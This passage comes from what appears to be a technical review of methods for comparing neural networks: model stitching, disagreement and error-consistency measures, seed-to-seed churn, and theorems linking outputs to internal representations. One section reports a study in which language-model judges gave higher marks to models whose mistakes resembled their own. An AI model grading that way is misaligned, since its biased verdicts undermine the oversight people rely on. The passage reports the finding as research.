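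Smith and colleagues then put the early layers of the colour networks into the shape network and trained the maps on the main dataset. At all five places where they cut the networks, the hybrid was more accurate than the shape network alone. By the usual standard, this makes the networks fully compatible, even though the colour networks ignore shape and the shape network uses only shape.

The colour network's layers might still have carried some information about shape, because its training images contained digits. Smith and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with one network trained on plain patches of colour and another trained on grey digits. They trained and tested the map on colour patches alone, so the hybrid received no digits as input. It was 100% accurate at every layer. This shows that late layers trained on shapes can sort colours once a map converts the colour information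 into a suitable form. The digit network had scored 99.0% on digits, but sorting colour patches is a much easier task, so the comparison does not show that stitching improved anything.

They found that stitching also worked without a first network. They drew ten random vectors, one per class, added noise to make 6,000 samples of each, and fed these into the shape network through a map.

The reason is easiest to see just before the final classifier. An affine map can send ten points to any ten targets if the points span nine dimensions, as ten random vectors in a layer with hundreds of units almost certainly do. So if A's activations for the ten classes form tight, separate clusters, a map can move each cluster into the region that B's classifier assigns to that class, whatever the clusters originally represented.

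Something similar can happen with the example networks. The average of f and its swapped copy is the network g(x) = relu(2x). Its hidden activations (u, v) are (0.5, 0.5) at x = 1 and (0, 0) at x = −1. The map s(u, v) = (4u, 1 − 2u) turns these into (2, 0) and (0, 1), which are the activations of f, so the hybrid matches f on these two inputs. But at x = 0 the activations of g are also (0, 0), so the hybrid outputs 3 instead of 0.

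Bansal and colleagues concluded that separate training runs have "essentially the same internal representations". Given Smith and colleagues' work, it seems safer to conclude only that A's layers contain the information B needs for the task, in a form that one linear map can pass on. The evidence is probably strongest for middle layers, because stitching works fairly well in early layers even with an untrained network, and any good classifier keeps the classes apart in its last layers.

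### Stricter versions of the test

Direct matching rules out maps that get the right answer from the wrong activations. For f and its swapped copy, the best diagonal map under direct matching multiplies everything by 0, which correctly shows that no diagonal map matches the two layers. But direct matching counts every error equally, including errors in directions that B's late layers ignore. In Csiszárik and colleagues' experiments, the hybrid lost its accuracy under direct matching at several layers where training on the task found a good map. Direct matching also misses some differences in the information used, since the map from g to f reproduces f's activations exactly at both test inputs.

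Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, argue that one needs a good stitch in both directions. Let Z_A and Z_B be the activations of the two layers and Y the correct label. They call the layers functionally similar for this task if

I(Z_B; Y | Z_A) = I(Z_A; Y | Z_B) = 0,

which means that neither layer provides any information about the label that the other lacks. If B's late layers make the best possible use of Z_B and the map can be of any kind, a perfect stitch from A to B exists exactly when the first term is 0. It says nothing about the second term. For maps of a limited kind, they divide the hybrid's accuracy by that of the receiving network, do this in both directions, and keep the lower result.

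The networks for f and g show the difference. Putting the first layer of f into g works on every input, because a stitching map can discard the unit for negative x. The reverse stitch fails once the test includes a few more negative inputs, because the first layer of g outputs (0, 0) for all of them.

Almudévar and Ortega made 12,459 comparisons between layers of 58 trained image classifiers. The two directions often gave nearly equal results, but large differences were also common. A two-way test would probably reject many of the pairs of distant layers that Hernandez and colleagues could stitch together, because a linear map from an early layer to a late one would have to reproduce the computation of all the layers in between.

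It would not solve the problem of colour and shape. When each digit has its own colour, either one determines the label, so neither network has information about the label that the other lacks. A more demanding task can help. Almudévar and Ortega prove that similarity on a detailed task implies similarity on any coarser version of it, but not the reverse. On CIFAR-100, similarity between layers was almost always at least as high for classification into 20 broad groups as for classification into the 100 classes. The most demanding task is to reconstruct the input, where any difference in what the layers retain would count.

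*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* instead changes the inputs used to train the map:

1. Take a training image x and record the activations it produces in A's early layers.
2. Start from random noise and adjust it until it produces almost the same activations. Call the result x′. A's early layers can hardly tell it from x.
3. Train the map so that the hybrid's output on x′ matches B's own output on x′.
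4. Test the hybrid on ordinary images, scoring how well its class probabilities agree with B's.

If A and B ignore the same things, B also treats x and x′ alike, and the map works on both. If B uses something that A ignores, B's outputs on x and x′ differ, so the map learns the wrong answer for x.

For g and f, the input −5 can replace −1, because the first layer of g gives (0, 0) for both. The map then learns to output f(−5) = 15, so at x = −1 the hybrid gives 15 instead of 3. The test exposes the difference even if −1 and 1 are the only test inputs. The test works only if the map learns from B's outputs or activations. If the map is trained on the true labels, x′ has the same label as x, so there is no conflict.

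The experiments put the early layers of several ResNet-18 classifiers into one trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. One of the classifiers had been trained on images in which a coloured pixel revealed the class, and it did barely better than chance without that pixel. Its deep layers still scored as highly similar under standard stitching, even with direct matching. With the altered inputs, its similarity quickly dropped to chance level. Similarity also fell more steeply for a network with a different seed than for the network stitched to itself, and more steeply still for one trained with SimCLR. Even networks from two ordinary training runs therefore seem to differ in what they ignore, and standard stitching had not revealed this difference.

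Networks trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to cause mistakes, were more similar to one another on this test than ordinary networks were. The main results also held for VGG-16 and vision transformers, but all the experiments used image classifiers. A low score may partly reflect the synthetic inputs, which start as noise, because B may respond to them in ways that never matter for real photographs.

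## The same outputs on held-out and perturbed inputs

We can compare two networks' outputs by giving both the same inputs and counting how often their answers match. Unlike stitching, this doesn't require access to the networks' layers or a choice of connecting map.

If two classifiers label every photograph alike, nobody who uses them will notice that their weights differ. Comparing outputs doesn't require aligning units or pairing layers, so it works for any two architectures, or for a network and a person. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that it also works for models whose weights are unreleased and which are available only through an online interface. Disagreements are easy to interpret, because one can look at the inputs that produced them.

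### Counting disagreements

The simplest measure is the share of N inputs on which the labels differ:

d = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[ŷᵢ ≠ ŷᵢ′].

Here ŷᵢ and ŷᵢ′ are the two networks' labels for input i, and the bracket is 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise. Agreement is 1 − d. The inputs should be held out, because two networks that have memorised their training examples will agree on those anyway.

Accuracy limits how much two networks can disagree. With error rates e₁ and e₂, Klabunde and colleagues give the range of d as |e₁ − e₂| to e₁ + e₂ (or 1, if the sum is larger). Two very accurate classifiers therefore agree on most inputs simply because both are right. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann corrected for this in *Beyond accuracy* (2020), which compares image classifiers with people. Their measure, error consistency, is

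k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp), with c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂).

Here c_obs is the share of inputs on which the two networks are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if networks with accuracies a₁ and a₂ made independent errors.

Take two classifiers that are each 90% accurate. The table shows what happens as their errors overlap more.

| How the errors fall | Both right | Both wrong | Error consistency | Label agreement |
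|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never on the same input | 80% | 0% | −0.11 | 80% |
| Independently | 81% | 1% | 0 | 81% to 82% |
| Half of them shared | 85% | 5% | 0.44 | 85% to 90% |
| Always on the same inputs | 90% | 10% | 1 | 90% to 100% |

Label agreement is a range in most rows because two wrong answers may or may not match. These two classifiers would reach 82% agreement even if their errors were unrelated, and their agreement could not be lower than 80%.

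Cohen's kappa, an older correction, adjusts for the agreement expected by chance from how often each network predicts each class, but not for the agreement expected from the networks' accuracy. With ten equally common classes, chance agreement is 10%, so two 90% accurate classifiers with independent errors still score about 0.79.

Labels also hide confidence. Goel and colleagues give the example of two models with probabilities (0.49, 0.51) and (0.51, 0.49), which pick different labels but hardly differ, while (0.99, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.49) give the same label with very different confidence. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the probabilities themselves:

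JSD = (1/2N) Σᵢ [KL(pᵢ‖mᵢ) + KL(qᵢ‖mᵢ)], where mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ)/2 and KL(p‖m) = Σ_c p_c ln(p_c/m_c).

The divergence ranges from 0 to ln 2, or about 0.69. It is 0.0002 for the first pair of models and 0.19 for the second.

For language models, one can apply the same formula to the next-token probabilities at each position in a fixed text, then average over positions. Both models need the same text as input, because if each continued from its own output, they would predict from different contexts after the first difference. The comparison also requires that the models share a token vocabulary and that their full probabilities are available, which online interfaces often provide only in part.

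### How much a network disagrees with itself

Two copies of a network with identical weights can give different answers, so some disagreement is no evidence of a difference between models.

Sampling is usually the largest cause of differences between a model's answers to the same input. A language model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities pᵢ, so two draws match with probability Σᵢ pᵢ². If one answer has a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, two draws differ 18% of the time. Always taking the most probable token removes this source of disagreement, as does comparing probabilities instead of answers.

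Rounding is harder to remove. In 32-bit arithmetic, (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ gives 0, because 10⁸ + 1 rounds to 10⁸, while (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 gives 1. A graphics processor splits long sums into parts, and the split can depend on the hardware, the software and how many requests it handles in one batch. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019) lists the order of additions and the automatic choice of algorithm among the reasons training runs vary. Both can also affect the outputs of a finished network, though the errors do not build up as they do over thousands of training steps.

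In a classifier, rounding changes the label only when the top two classes are almost tied. Generated text is more sensitive to rounding because a near tie can occur at any token, and one changed token alters the context for all later ones. If rounding changed one token in 10,000, about 9.5% of 1,000-token answers would diverge.

To measure this floor, one runs each network twice on the test inputs, with the sampling settings, batch sizes and hardware of the real comparison, and reports how often it disagrees with itself beside how often the two networks disagree. If A differs from itself on 2% of inputs and from B on 2.1%, there is almost no evidence that the networks differ.

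### How much separate runs disagree

The share of inputs on which two training runs disagree is usually much larger than the difference in their accuracies. In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, Prastalo and Jablonka (2026) retrained small networks on nine chemistry and materials benchmarks. Each run used a bootstrap sample, drawn with replacement from the same training set, so any two runs shared about 40% of the examples. On average, the accuracies of two runs differed by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points, but 8.0% to 21.8% of their predicted labels differed.

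These numbers probably overstate the effect of changing the seed alone, since the training data changed too. The datasets were also small, with 304 to 4,658 training examples. But a laboratory that retrains its model on new measurements also changes the training data, and its decisions can change a lot as a result. When Prastalo and Jablonka used the networks to choose ten candidates for the next experiment, the overlap between the shortlists from different runs (candidates in both lists divided by candidates in either) was between 0.03 and 0.56.

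### Whether the disagreement is only noise

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, argues that most differences in accuracy between runs are noise from a finite test set. Jordan trained a nine-layer image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the seed. Accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 points, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points.

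Jordan split the test set in half to check whether high-scoring runs had produced better networks or were just lucky. The quarter of runs that scored best on one half scored only 0.02 points above average on the other, so their advantage did not carry over to new images.

The argument rests on how errors fall within a run. Jordan found that a mistake on one image hardly changes the chance of a mistake on another. For example, 36.2% of runs classified one image correctly and 60.7% another. Independence predicts that 21.97% would get both right, and 21.83% did. If a share εᵢ of runs gets image i wrong, independent errors on n test images give the accuracy a variance of

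(1/n²) Σᵢ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the observed 0.149. From the small difference, Jordan estimates that accuracy over the whole distribution of such images varies by only 0.033 points.

Jiang and colleagues (2021) found that of the images that 30% to 40% of runs call a cat, about 30% to 40% are cats. This calibration helps to explain why test scores vary between runs. Jordan proves that, for two classes, it produces a variance of about the error rate divided by 2n on a test set of n images, when accuracy over the whole distribution hardly varies.

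The result holds only when training is stable and has run to completion, and when the test inputs resemble the training data. Jordan estimated the real spread at 0.52 points after 4 passes through the data instead of 64. The estimate was 2.08 points for fine-tuned copies of BERT-large, compared with 0.21 for the smaller BERT-base.

Even where it holds, it concerns average accuracy, not individual answers. Two runs differ on whether they get image i right with probability 2εᵢ(1 − εᵢ). Jordan's predicted standard deviation implies that this probability averages about 4.2% over the test set, so two runs of almost equal quality still differ in this way on about 420 of 10,000 images. On the image that 36.2% of runs got right, the probability is 46%.

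By calculating error consistency from these figures, we can compare the image classifiers with two of the chemistry benchmarks, BBB-Martins (whether molecules enter the brain) and BACE (whether they block an enzyme).

| Task | Accuracy | One run right, the other wrong | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, new seed | 94.4% | 4.2% | 0.60 |
| BBB-Martins, new bootstrap | 86.7% | 8.0% | 0.65 |
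| BACE, new bootstrap | 77.9% | 16.1% | 0.53 |

The BACE networks disagree almost four times as often as the CIFAR-10 networks, but most of that gap comes from their lower accuracy.

The table also shows why error consistency must be interpreted carefully. A positive value doesn't necessarily mean that two networks use similar strategies, although *Beyond accuracy* interprets it as a sign that they do. Two runs with different seeds are independent draws from the same training recipe, so their errors on any given image are independent. They score above 0 across the test set only because some images are hard for nearly every run. Two networks with different strategies would also score above 0 if both made more errors on blurred photographs.

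The 4.2% disagreement is negligible for ranking training methods by accuracy, but it matters to someone whose application or medical scan is among those cases, because their result depends on the seed.

### Remedies that reduce it

Fixing the seed does not reliably make training reproducible, because rounding can still vary between runs and even a tiny change early in training can lead to a different network.

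Averaging works better when the averaged networks vary in whatever differs between runs. Bagging trains several networks on different bootstraps and averages their predictions. Prastalo and Jablonka found that bagging five networks cut churn by 40% to 54% on every benchmark without lowering accuracy, but took five times the computation. Their own method, twin-bootstrap, trains two networks together on different bootstraps and penalises differences between their predictions. On BACE it reduced churn from 16.1% to 5.7%. Its churn was a median of 45% lower than that of two-network bagging, which takes about as much computation. It did better than five-network bagging on five of the eight benchmarks not used to tune it, and worse on the other three.

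Three popular techniques had no reliable effect on churn in the same tests: deep ensembles (averaging networks with different initial weights), Monte Carlo dropout (averaging predictions made with random units switched off) and stochastic weight averaging (averaging weights from the later part of one run). Their effects ranged from a 22.3% fall in churn to a 12.5% rise, depending on the dataset. All three keep the training sample fixed, so they cannot average out differences caused by changing the sample. They might do better when only the seed changes, but Prastalo and Jablonka did not test this.

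### When training provably brings agreement

Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, prove that independently trained networks must agree under certain conditions. Their main results are for networks that predict a number, with disagreement defined as the average squared difference D = E[(f₁(x) − f₂(x))²]. If f̄ is the average of the two predictions and MSE is the mean squared error, then

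D(f₁, f₂) = 2·[MSE(f₁) + MSE(f₂) − 2·MSE(f̄)].

Suppose the right answer is 0 and the networks predict 1 and −1. Each has a squared error of 1 and their average has none, so the formula gives 4, which is the squared difference between 1 and −1. Averaging two networks that disagree always reduces their error, so if averaging would gain little, they cannot disagree much.

The average of two ReLU networks with n units each is itself a network with 2n units, since one can run the two side by side and average their outputs. Its error therefore cannot be lower than R(2n), the lowest error that any network with 2n units can reach. If both networks come within ε of R(n), then

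D(f₁, f₂) ≤ 4·[R(n) − R(2n) + ε].

With R(n) = 0.100, R(2n) = 0.098 and ε = 0.001, D is at most 0.012, so the networks' predictions typically differ by at most about 0.11. The networks need not be accurate, and their weights can be far apart.

The condition on ε is the difficult one. Each network's error must be close to the lowest possible at its size, over every way of connecting the units, and nobody can check this for a large trained network. Eaton and colleagues suggest plotting error against size and choosing a size where the curve is flat. But a measured curve shows the error that training achieved, so it could also be flat because training stopped short of the lowest possible error at both sizes.

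The bound may also shrink slowly. Eaton and colleagues note that error typically falls towards its limit as n^(−γ), with γ between 0.05 and 0.5 for large networks. Ignoring ε, halving the bound then takes four times as many units at γ = 0.5 and about a million times as many at γ = 0.05. A small D does not guarantee that the two networks assign the same labels. Predictions of 0.49 and 0.51 add only 0.0004 to D but fall on opposite sides of a threshold at 0.5.

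Their result for stacking, which fits a linear regression to the predictions of k separately trained models, assumes less about training. Only the final regression has to be optimal, and the underlying models can come from any training procedure. The expected disagreement between two such stacks is at most four times the drop in expected error from using 2k models instead of k.

### Shared mistakes among language models

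Networks from different developers can agree more than their accuracies explain. Goel and colleagues measured this with CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement), which extends error consistency to multiple-choice questions. It keeps the formula for k but replaces its two ingredients:

- c_obs is the average over questions of Σₒ p₁(o)p₂(o), the chance that answers sampled from the two models match.
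- c_exp is p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂)·w, where p̄ is a model's average probability for the correct option and w is the average of 1/(number of options − 1).

Two different wrong answers now count as a disagreement, and confidence matters.

One study measured how much the mistakes of 130 language models from a public leaderboard overlapped on two sets of difficult questions. It sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group that came from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. Harder questions raised the similarity only slightly, so difficulty did not seem to explain the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

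But CAPA is not a test of identity, because a model can score 0 against an exact copy of itself. This happens if the model gives the correct option a probability of 0.9 on every two-option question, since c_obs and c_exp are then both 0.82. Models with probabilities closer to 0 and 1 can score higher, so if stronger models are also more confident, that could account for part of the trend. Confidence is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Goel and colleagues found consistent trends with other similarity measures.

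Because of this overlap, one model's check on another may not be independent. When nine language models graded other models' written answers without seeing the correct solutions, they gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation between marks and similarity of mistakes was between 0.35 and 0.65. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% versus 41%).

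### What perturbed inputs add

Held-out inputs can only reveal differences that ordinary data happen to trigger. A perturbation test deliberately changes the inputs, and the differences it can reveal depend on the kind of change.

| Perturbation | Example | What it can reveal if the networks respond differently |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Small random changes to pixels | One network's answer is closer to tipping over |
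| Paraphrase | "Who wrote it?" becomes "Who is the author?" | One network depends on particular words |
| Word order | "The dog bit the man" becomes "The man bit the dog" | One network takes little account of order |
| Optimised input | A search for the change that drives the outputs furthest apart | A region where the functions differ, however rare |

Comparing two networks on altered inputs is more informative if we record whether each network changes its answer, as well as whether their final answers match. Two networks may ignore word order, for example, yet disagree on a sentence both before and after its words are rearranged. ModelDiff, one of the measures in the survey by Klabunde and colleagues, uses this idea. It measures how far each altered input moves a network's output, then compares the resulting list of shifts with the other network's. A related measure builds inputs that fool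 one network and counts how often they also fool the other.

Accuracy usually falls on perturbed inputs, so the correction for chance matters more. Suppose two classifiers are 94% accurate and agree on whether they are right on 95% of clean images. With noise, their accuracy drops to 60% and that agreement to 79%. Error consistency, which corrects the agreement for chance, is 0.56 in both cases, so the noise has made the classifiers less accurate without making their errors less alike. Comparing each network with itself gives the minimum disagreement to expect, and comparing two ordinary runs of one training recipe gives the usual disagreement under the same noise.

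An optimised search can find differences that random testing would almost never reach, but finding none is only weak evidence that two networks match. Suppose f(x) = relu(2x) + 3·relu(−x) and g(x) = relu(2x). Their outputs differ by 3·relu(−x), which is 0 for every positive x. A search that starts at x = 1 and follows the slope of this difference never moves, because the slope there is 0. It finds no difference, even though the networks disagree on every negative number.

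### No disagreement in n inputs

Random testing does allow a guarantee. If two networks disagree on a share p of inputs, the chance that n independently drawn inputs show no disagreement is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because −ln 0.05 is about 3.0. After 1,000 inputs without a disagreement, one can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 0.3%. After 10,000, the limit is 0.03%, which would still allow 300 different answers in a million. To show that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million inputs.

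The bound applies only to inputs from the same distribution as the test inputs. Testing f and g on positive numbers doesn't limit how often they disagree on negative ones.

The inputs must also be independent. Fifty questions with 100 paraphrases each are not 5,000 independent inputs, because a network that answers one version of a question correctly will probably answer the others correctly too. If only the questions are independent draws, it is safer to use n = 50, which gives a limit of about 6% on the share of questions where at least one of the tested paraphrases would separate the networks. Optimised inputs give no such limit, because they are not random draws from any distribution of interest.

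## Whether networks with the same outputs have the same internals

Some people count two networks as the same model if they always give the same outputs, even if their internals differ. Others hold that networks with the same outputs can compute them in different ways, and that the computation matters to anyone who wants to explain a network, edit it or check it for a hidden mechanism.

Output tests cannalways identify the computation inside a network. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two small systems of noisy units, one with feedback between its units and the other a simple chain. At the moment of response, both produce each output with exactly the same probability, so no number of input-output trials can tell them apart. Recording a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 for the right system after about 17 trials. But this pair was deliberately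 constructed, like Lžičař's two adding systems. The practical disagreement is about how much ordinarily trained networks differ inside.

### Fifty transformers with almost the same answers

Konda's 50 transformers have very similar outputs. Each has two layers and about 500,000 weights. They classify elliptic curves as rank 0 or rank 1, where the rank roughly counts a curve's independent infinite families of rational solutions. The input is a list of 128 numbers, called Frobenius traces, which come from counting a curve's solutions in modular arithmetic.

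On average, two networks agreed on 99.2% of the test curves, and every pair agreed on at least 98.8%. Much of this agreement follows from accuracy alone. Each network is right about 99.1% of the time and there are only two possible answers, so networks with independent errors would agree on about 98.2% of the curves. The networks share some of their mistakes, but far from all. Their error consistency, which corrects for the agreement expected from independent errors, is about 0.55, close to the 0.60 for Jordan's CIFAR-10 classifiers.

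The networks look unrelated along the straight lines between their weights. Konda measured accuracy at 21 points along the line between each of the 1,225 pairs, and defined the barrier as the shortfall from 100% at the worst point. Barriers ranged from 0.18 to 0.89 and averaged 0.556. A barrier of 0.89 means 11% accuracy on a two-way choice, which is far worse than guessing.

Konda did not align the networks first, so the barriers do not show that aligned networks would differ. Konda expects symmetry to explain the barriers, and the near-identical outputs fit that explanation. But they would also fit networks that do the same steps in different layers, like the pair that Ainsworth and colleagues built by hand, so Konda seems too quick to take them as strong confirmation. Aligning the 50 networks first would be a much better test.

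Konda did find several things in common inside them:

- In all 50, the first layer's attention favours prime positions in the list, by a factor of between 2.1 and 50. This makes sense, because the traces at prime positions determine all the others.
- A linear readout of the final representation recovers the logarithm of L(E,1), a number that theory ties to the rank, with an average R² of 0.944 on rank-0 curves.
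- The feed-forward part of the second layer contributes most to the answer, on average 3.2 times as much as the same part of the first layer.

These are coarse similarities. Konda traced the computation to individual units in only one network, the one whose answers were most typical. In that network, 20 of the 512 units in the second feed-forward part were enough to separate the ranks almost perfectly. Several of those units weight the primes much like the Mestre-Nagao sum, a known formula for estimating rank. The other networks may use the same formula, but the published evidence does not show this for individual units.

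The shared attention pattern is also weaker evidence of shared internals than it seems. When Konda replaced the activations at one position with those from another curve, position 31 had the largest effect on the answer, though it received less than 1% of the attention in the head examined. Position 11 received the most attention but was not among the ten most influential positions. Two networks could therefore attend to the same positions but use them differently.

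### One function, many hidden layers

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) works out exactly how much the hidden layer of a two-layer network with no ReLU can vary without changing the function the network computes. The network's output is W₂W₁x and its hidden activations are W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output the same but can change the hidden activations a lot.

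Three networks, each with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, are enough to show what can happen. Semicolons separate the rows of each matrix.

| Network | W₁ | W₂ | Hidden activations for (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0; 0, 1) | (1, 0; 0, 1) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
| B | (1, 1; 0, 0.1) | (1, −10; 0, 10) | (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
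| C | (1, 0; 0, 1) | (0, 1; 1, 0) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (0, 1) and (1, 0) |

Networks A and B give the same output for every input. In A, the two inputs produce hidden activations at right angles. In B, the activations point in nearly the same direction (their cosine is 0.995), and large output weights amplify the small difference between them. Networks A and C have identical hidden layers, but C swaps A's answers. Neither the function nor the hidden representation determines the other, because the output weights can compensate for a change in the hidden layer or change the function on their own.

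Braun and colleagues describe all the weight settings that reach the lowest possible training error, and identify four types of solution. In the table, the columns of X are the training inputs, and the similarities are the dot products between the hidden activations for each pair of inputs.

| Type of solution | What it minimises besides training error | Similarities in the hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
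| General linear | Nothing | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | ‖W₂W₁‖² | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation norm | ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Fixed by the training data |
| Minimum weight norm | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Fixed by the training data |

General linear solutions can differ on input directions that never occur in training, while least-squares solutions all compute the same function. For both types, the hidden layer is so loosely constrained that Braun and colleagues could choose weights that made the training items' hidden activations form a picture of an elephant, while the outputs still placed each item correctly in a hierarchy of categories.

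Within each of the two minimum-norm types, the hidden activations of different networks can differ only by a rotation or reflection, which CKA ignores. But the two types generally give different similarities between the hidden activations for different inputs. Two networks of different types can therefore compute the same function and still have hidden layers that don't match, even though the training data determine each layer up to rotation or reflection. The layers are sure to match only if the training inputs are whitened, meaning uncorrelated and equally spread in every direction.

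What could push a network towards a fixed representation? One might expect robustness to noisy inputs to do it, or good performance on new data. Neither does in these networks, and A and B make the reason plain: both quantities depend only on what the network outputs, and A and B output the same thing for every input, noisy or new. In general, random input noise of variance σ² adds

(σ²/2)·‖W₂W₁‖²

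to the expected loss. Only the product W₂W₁ appears, so input noise favours least-squares solutions and leaves their hidden layers free.

Noise in the weights is different. With the noise scaled suitably to the data, the expected loss for P training examples is

(‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² + c)/(2P),

where c is the same for every solution. With (1, 0) and (0, 1) as the training inputs, the first two terms add up to 4 for network A and about 203 for network B. Small random errors in the weights therefore do far more damage to B. Only solutions of the minimum-representation-norm type minimise this loss, so robustness to weight noise does tie the hidden layer to the task. It also means that the difference between A and B is not idle. It would show up in the outputs as soon as someone rounded the weights to save memory.

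Nonlinear networks, like linear ones, can compute the same function with different internals. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on handwritten digits, then adjusted it until its activations for 1,024 training images together resembled two elephants, without changing its predicted class for any training image. They also changed the hidden layer without altering the function at all, for example by adding units with output weights of zero. Most such changes made the network more sensitive to noise in its weights, as in the linear case.

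Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) prove in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* that a broad class of symmetries in networks with one hidden layer can change the activations only by adding, duplicating or scaling units. The more spare units a network has, the more its representation can vary while its function stays fixed. With enough spare units, two networks that compute exactly the same function can have almost uncorrelated similarity matrices. Here too, choosing the solution with the smallest norm restores a unique arrangement under suitable conditions, and gives each unit's feature a weight that reflects its contribution to the function.

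### When close outputs imply close representations

To be useful for trained networks, a theorem has to cover functions that are only nearly the same. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study models that give label y a probability proportional to

exp(h(x)·u(y)),

where h(x) is the last-layer representation of input x and u(y) is a vector of weights for the label. Most classifiers and language models have this form.

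If two such models give exactly equal probabilities on every input, and their vectors spread over all M dimensions of the representation (the "diversity" condition), then an invertible linear map turns one representation into the other. This is an identifiability theorem for activations, similar to those for weights. Probabilities that are only nearly equal under the usual measure, KL divergence, do not guarantee that the representations are even approximately related by such a map.

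Nielsen and colleagues prove this with a construction. They take a model whose inputs form one cluster per label and rearrange the clusters, moving each label's vector along with its cluster. Each input still gets the same top label, but that label has different neighbors. Then they lengthen the label vectors in both the original and the rearranged model, which makes both models more confident.

| Length of label vectors | KL divergence | Log-likelihood variance distance | Mean correlation between representations (CCA) |
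|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 1.3176 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 1.3171 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 1.3172 | 0.0010 |

The KL divergence between two models' outputs can be almost zero while their representations are unrelated. It weights each label by its probability, so when a model is confident, differences among the unlikely labels barely affect it. Suppose one model gives a photograph probabilities of 0.999 for "cat", 0.0009 for "dog" and 0.0001 for "truck", and another model reverses the last two. The divergence is only about 0.002, though the ratio of "dog" to "truck" is 9 in the first model and 1/9 in the second. That ratio depends on where the photograph lies relative to the other classes in the model's representation space.

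The distance in the third column compares log-probabilities, so unlikely labels count as well. Roughly, it scales each model's log-probabilities, subtracts one model's from the other's, and takes the largest spread in the difference over inputs or over labels. Nielsen and colleagues prove that if this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε. The result requires the diversity condition to hold for every suitable choice from all the labels but one. It also requires the log-probability ratios to vary between inputs and between labels, and certain covariance matrices to be invertible.

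The guarantee is hard to use in practice because it is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two dimensions and 0.001 for 500. None of the CIFAR-10 networks that Nielsen and colleagues trained were close enough for it to apply. The guarantee also covers only the last layer, and extending it to earlier layers would require identifiability results that do not yet exist.

Their CIFAR-10 networks rearranged clusters much as the construction does. In one training run, the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in another between the automobiles and the horses. The two runs had nearly equal test losses (1.19 and 1.18), but the mean correlation between their representations was only 0.55, which shows that equal loss does not imply equal representations. This pair is not a natural example of the theorem, though, because the KL divergence between the two was about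 1.13, which is not small. The networks also had to fit ten classes into two dimensions, where clusters have few ways to be neighbours, so ordinary classifiers might differ less. In a simpler task with artificial data, wider networks differed less in both their outputs and their representations.

*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) takes the same approach with a distance between logits, the scores that a network turns into probabilities. A small logit distance guarantees high linear similarity between the representations. The KL divergence bounds the logit distance only under strong assumptions, and the bound is usually too loose to be informative. When the researchers trained one network to imitate another, matching logits preserved the original's representations better than minimising KL divergence did.

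### Similar representations, different answers

The opposite failure, as between networks A and C, also occurs in trained networks. In *Comparing Representational and Functional Similarity in Small Transformer Language Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers on sequences of balanced brackets with 20 bracket types, nested up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, a network has to find the most recent unclosed opening bracket. Second-layer attention generally does this by comparing nesting depths, so one would expect networks with similar queries and keys in that layer to make similar predictions.

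Friedman and colleagues compared networks by the CKA of their queries and keys and by how often their predictions agreed. The two measures moved together at nesting depths seen in training, where every network eventually became almost perfect on new bracket patterns. On more deeply nested sentences, wider networks had higher CKA but agreed on fewer predictions. The CKA of the second layer's feed-forward output tracked agreement better, so the choice of component partly explains the mismatch. But Friedman and colleagues chose the queries and keys because they understood the networks' algorithm, and nobody has that knowledge for most networks. They trained only three networks at each width, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

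In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) conclude that language models represent their input similarly but reason differently. They compared 14 models of 1.5 to 14 billion weights on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations, and checked some results on two larger models.

| Comparison | Average CKA |
|---|---|
| Problems that at most 4 of 14 models solved | 0.897 |
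| Problems that at least 10 of 14 models solved | 0.830 |
| Pairs of models that gave different answers | 0.951 |
| Pairs of models that gave the same answer | 0.906 |
| Layers before the "decision" | 0.875 |
| Layers after the "decision" | 0.274 |
| Untrained models | 0.864 |
| Trained models, in the same comparison | 0.612 |

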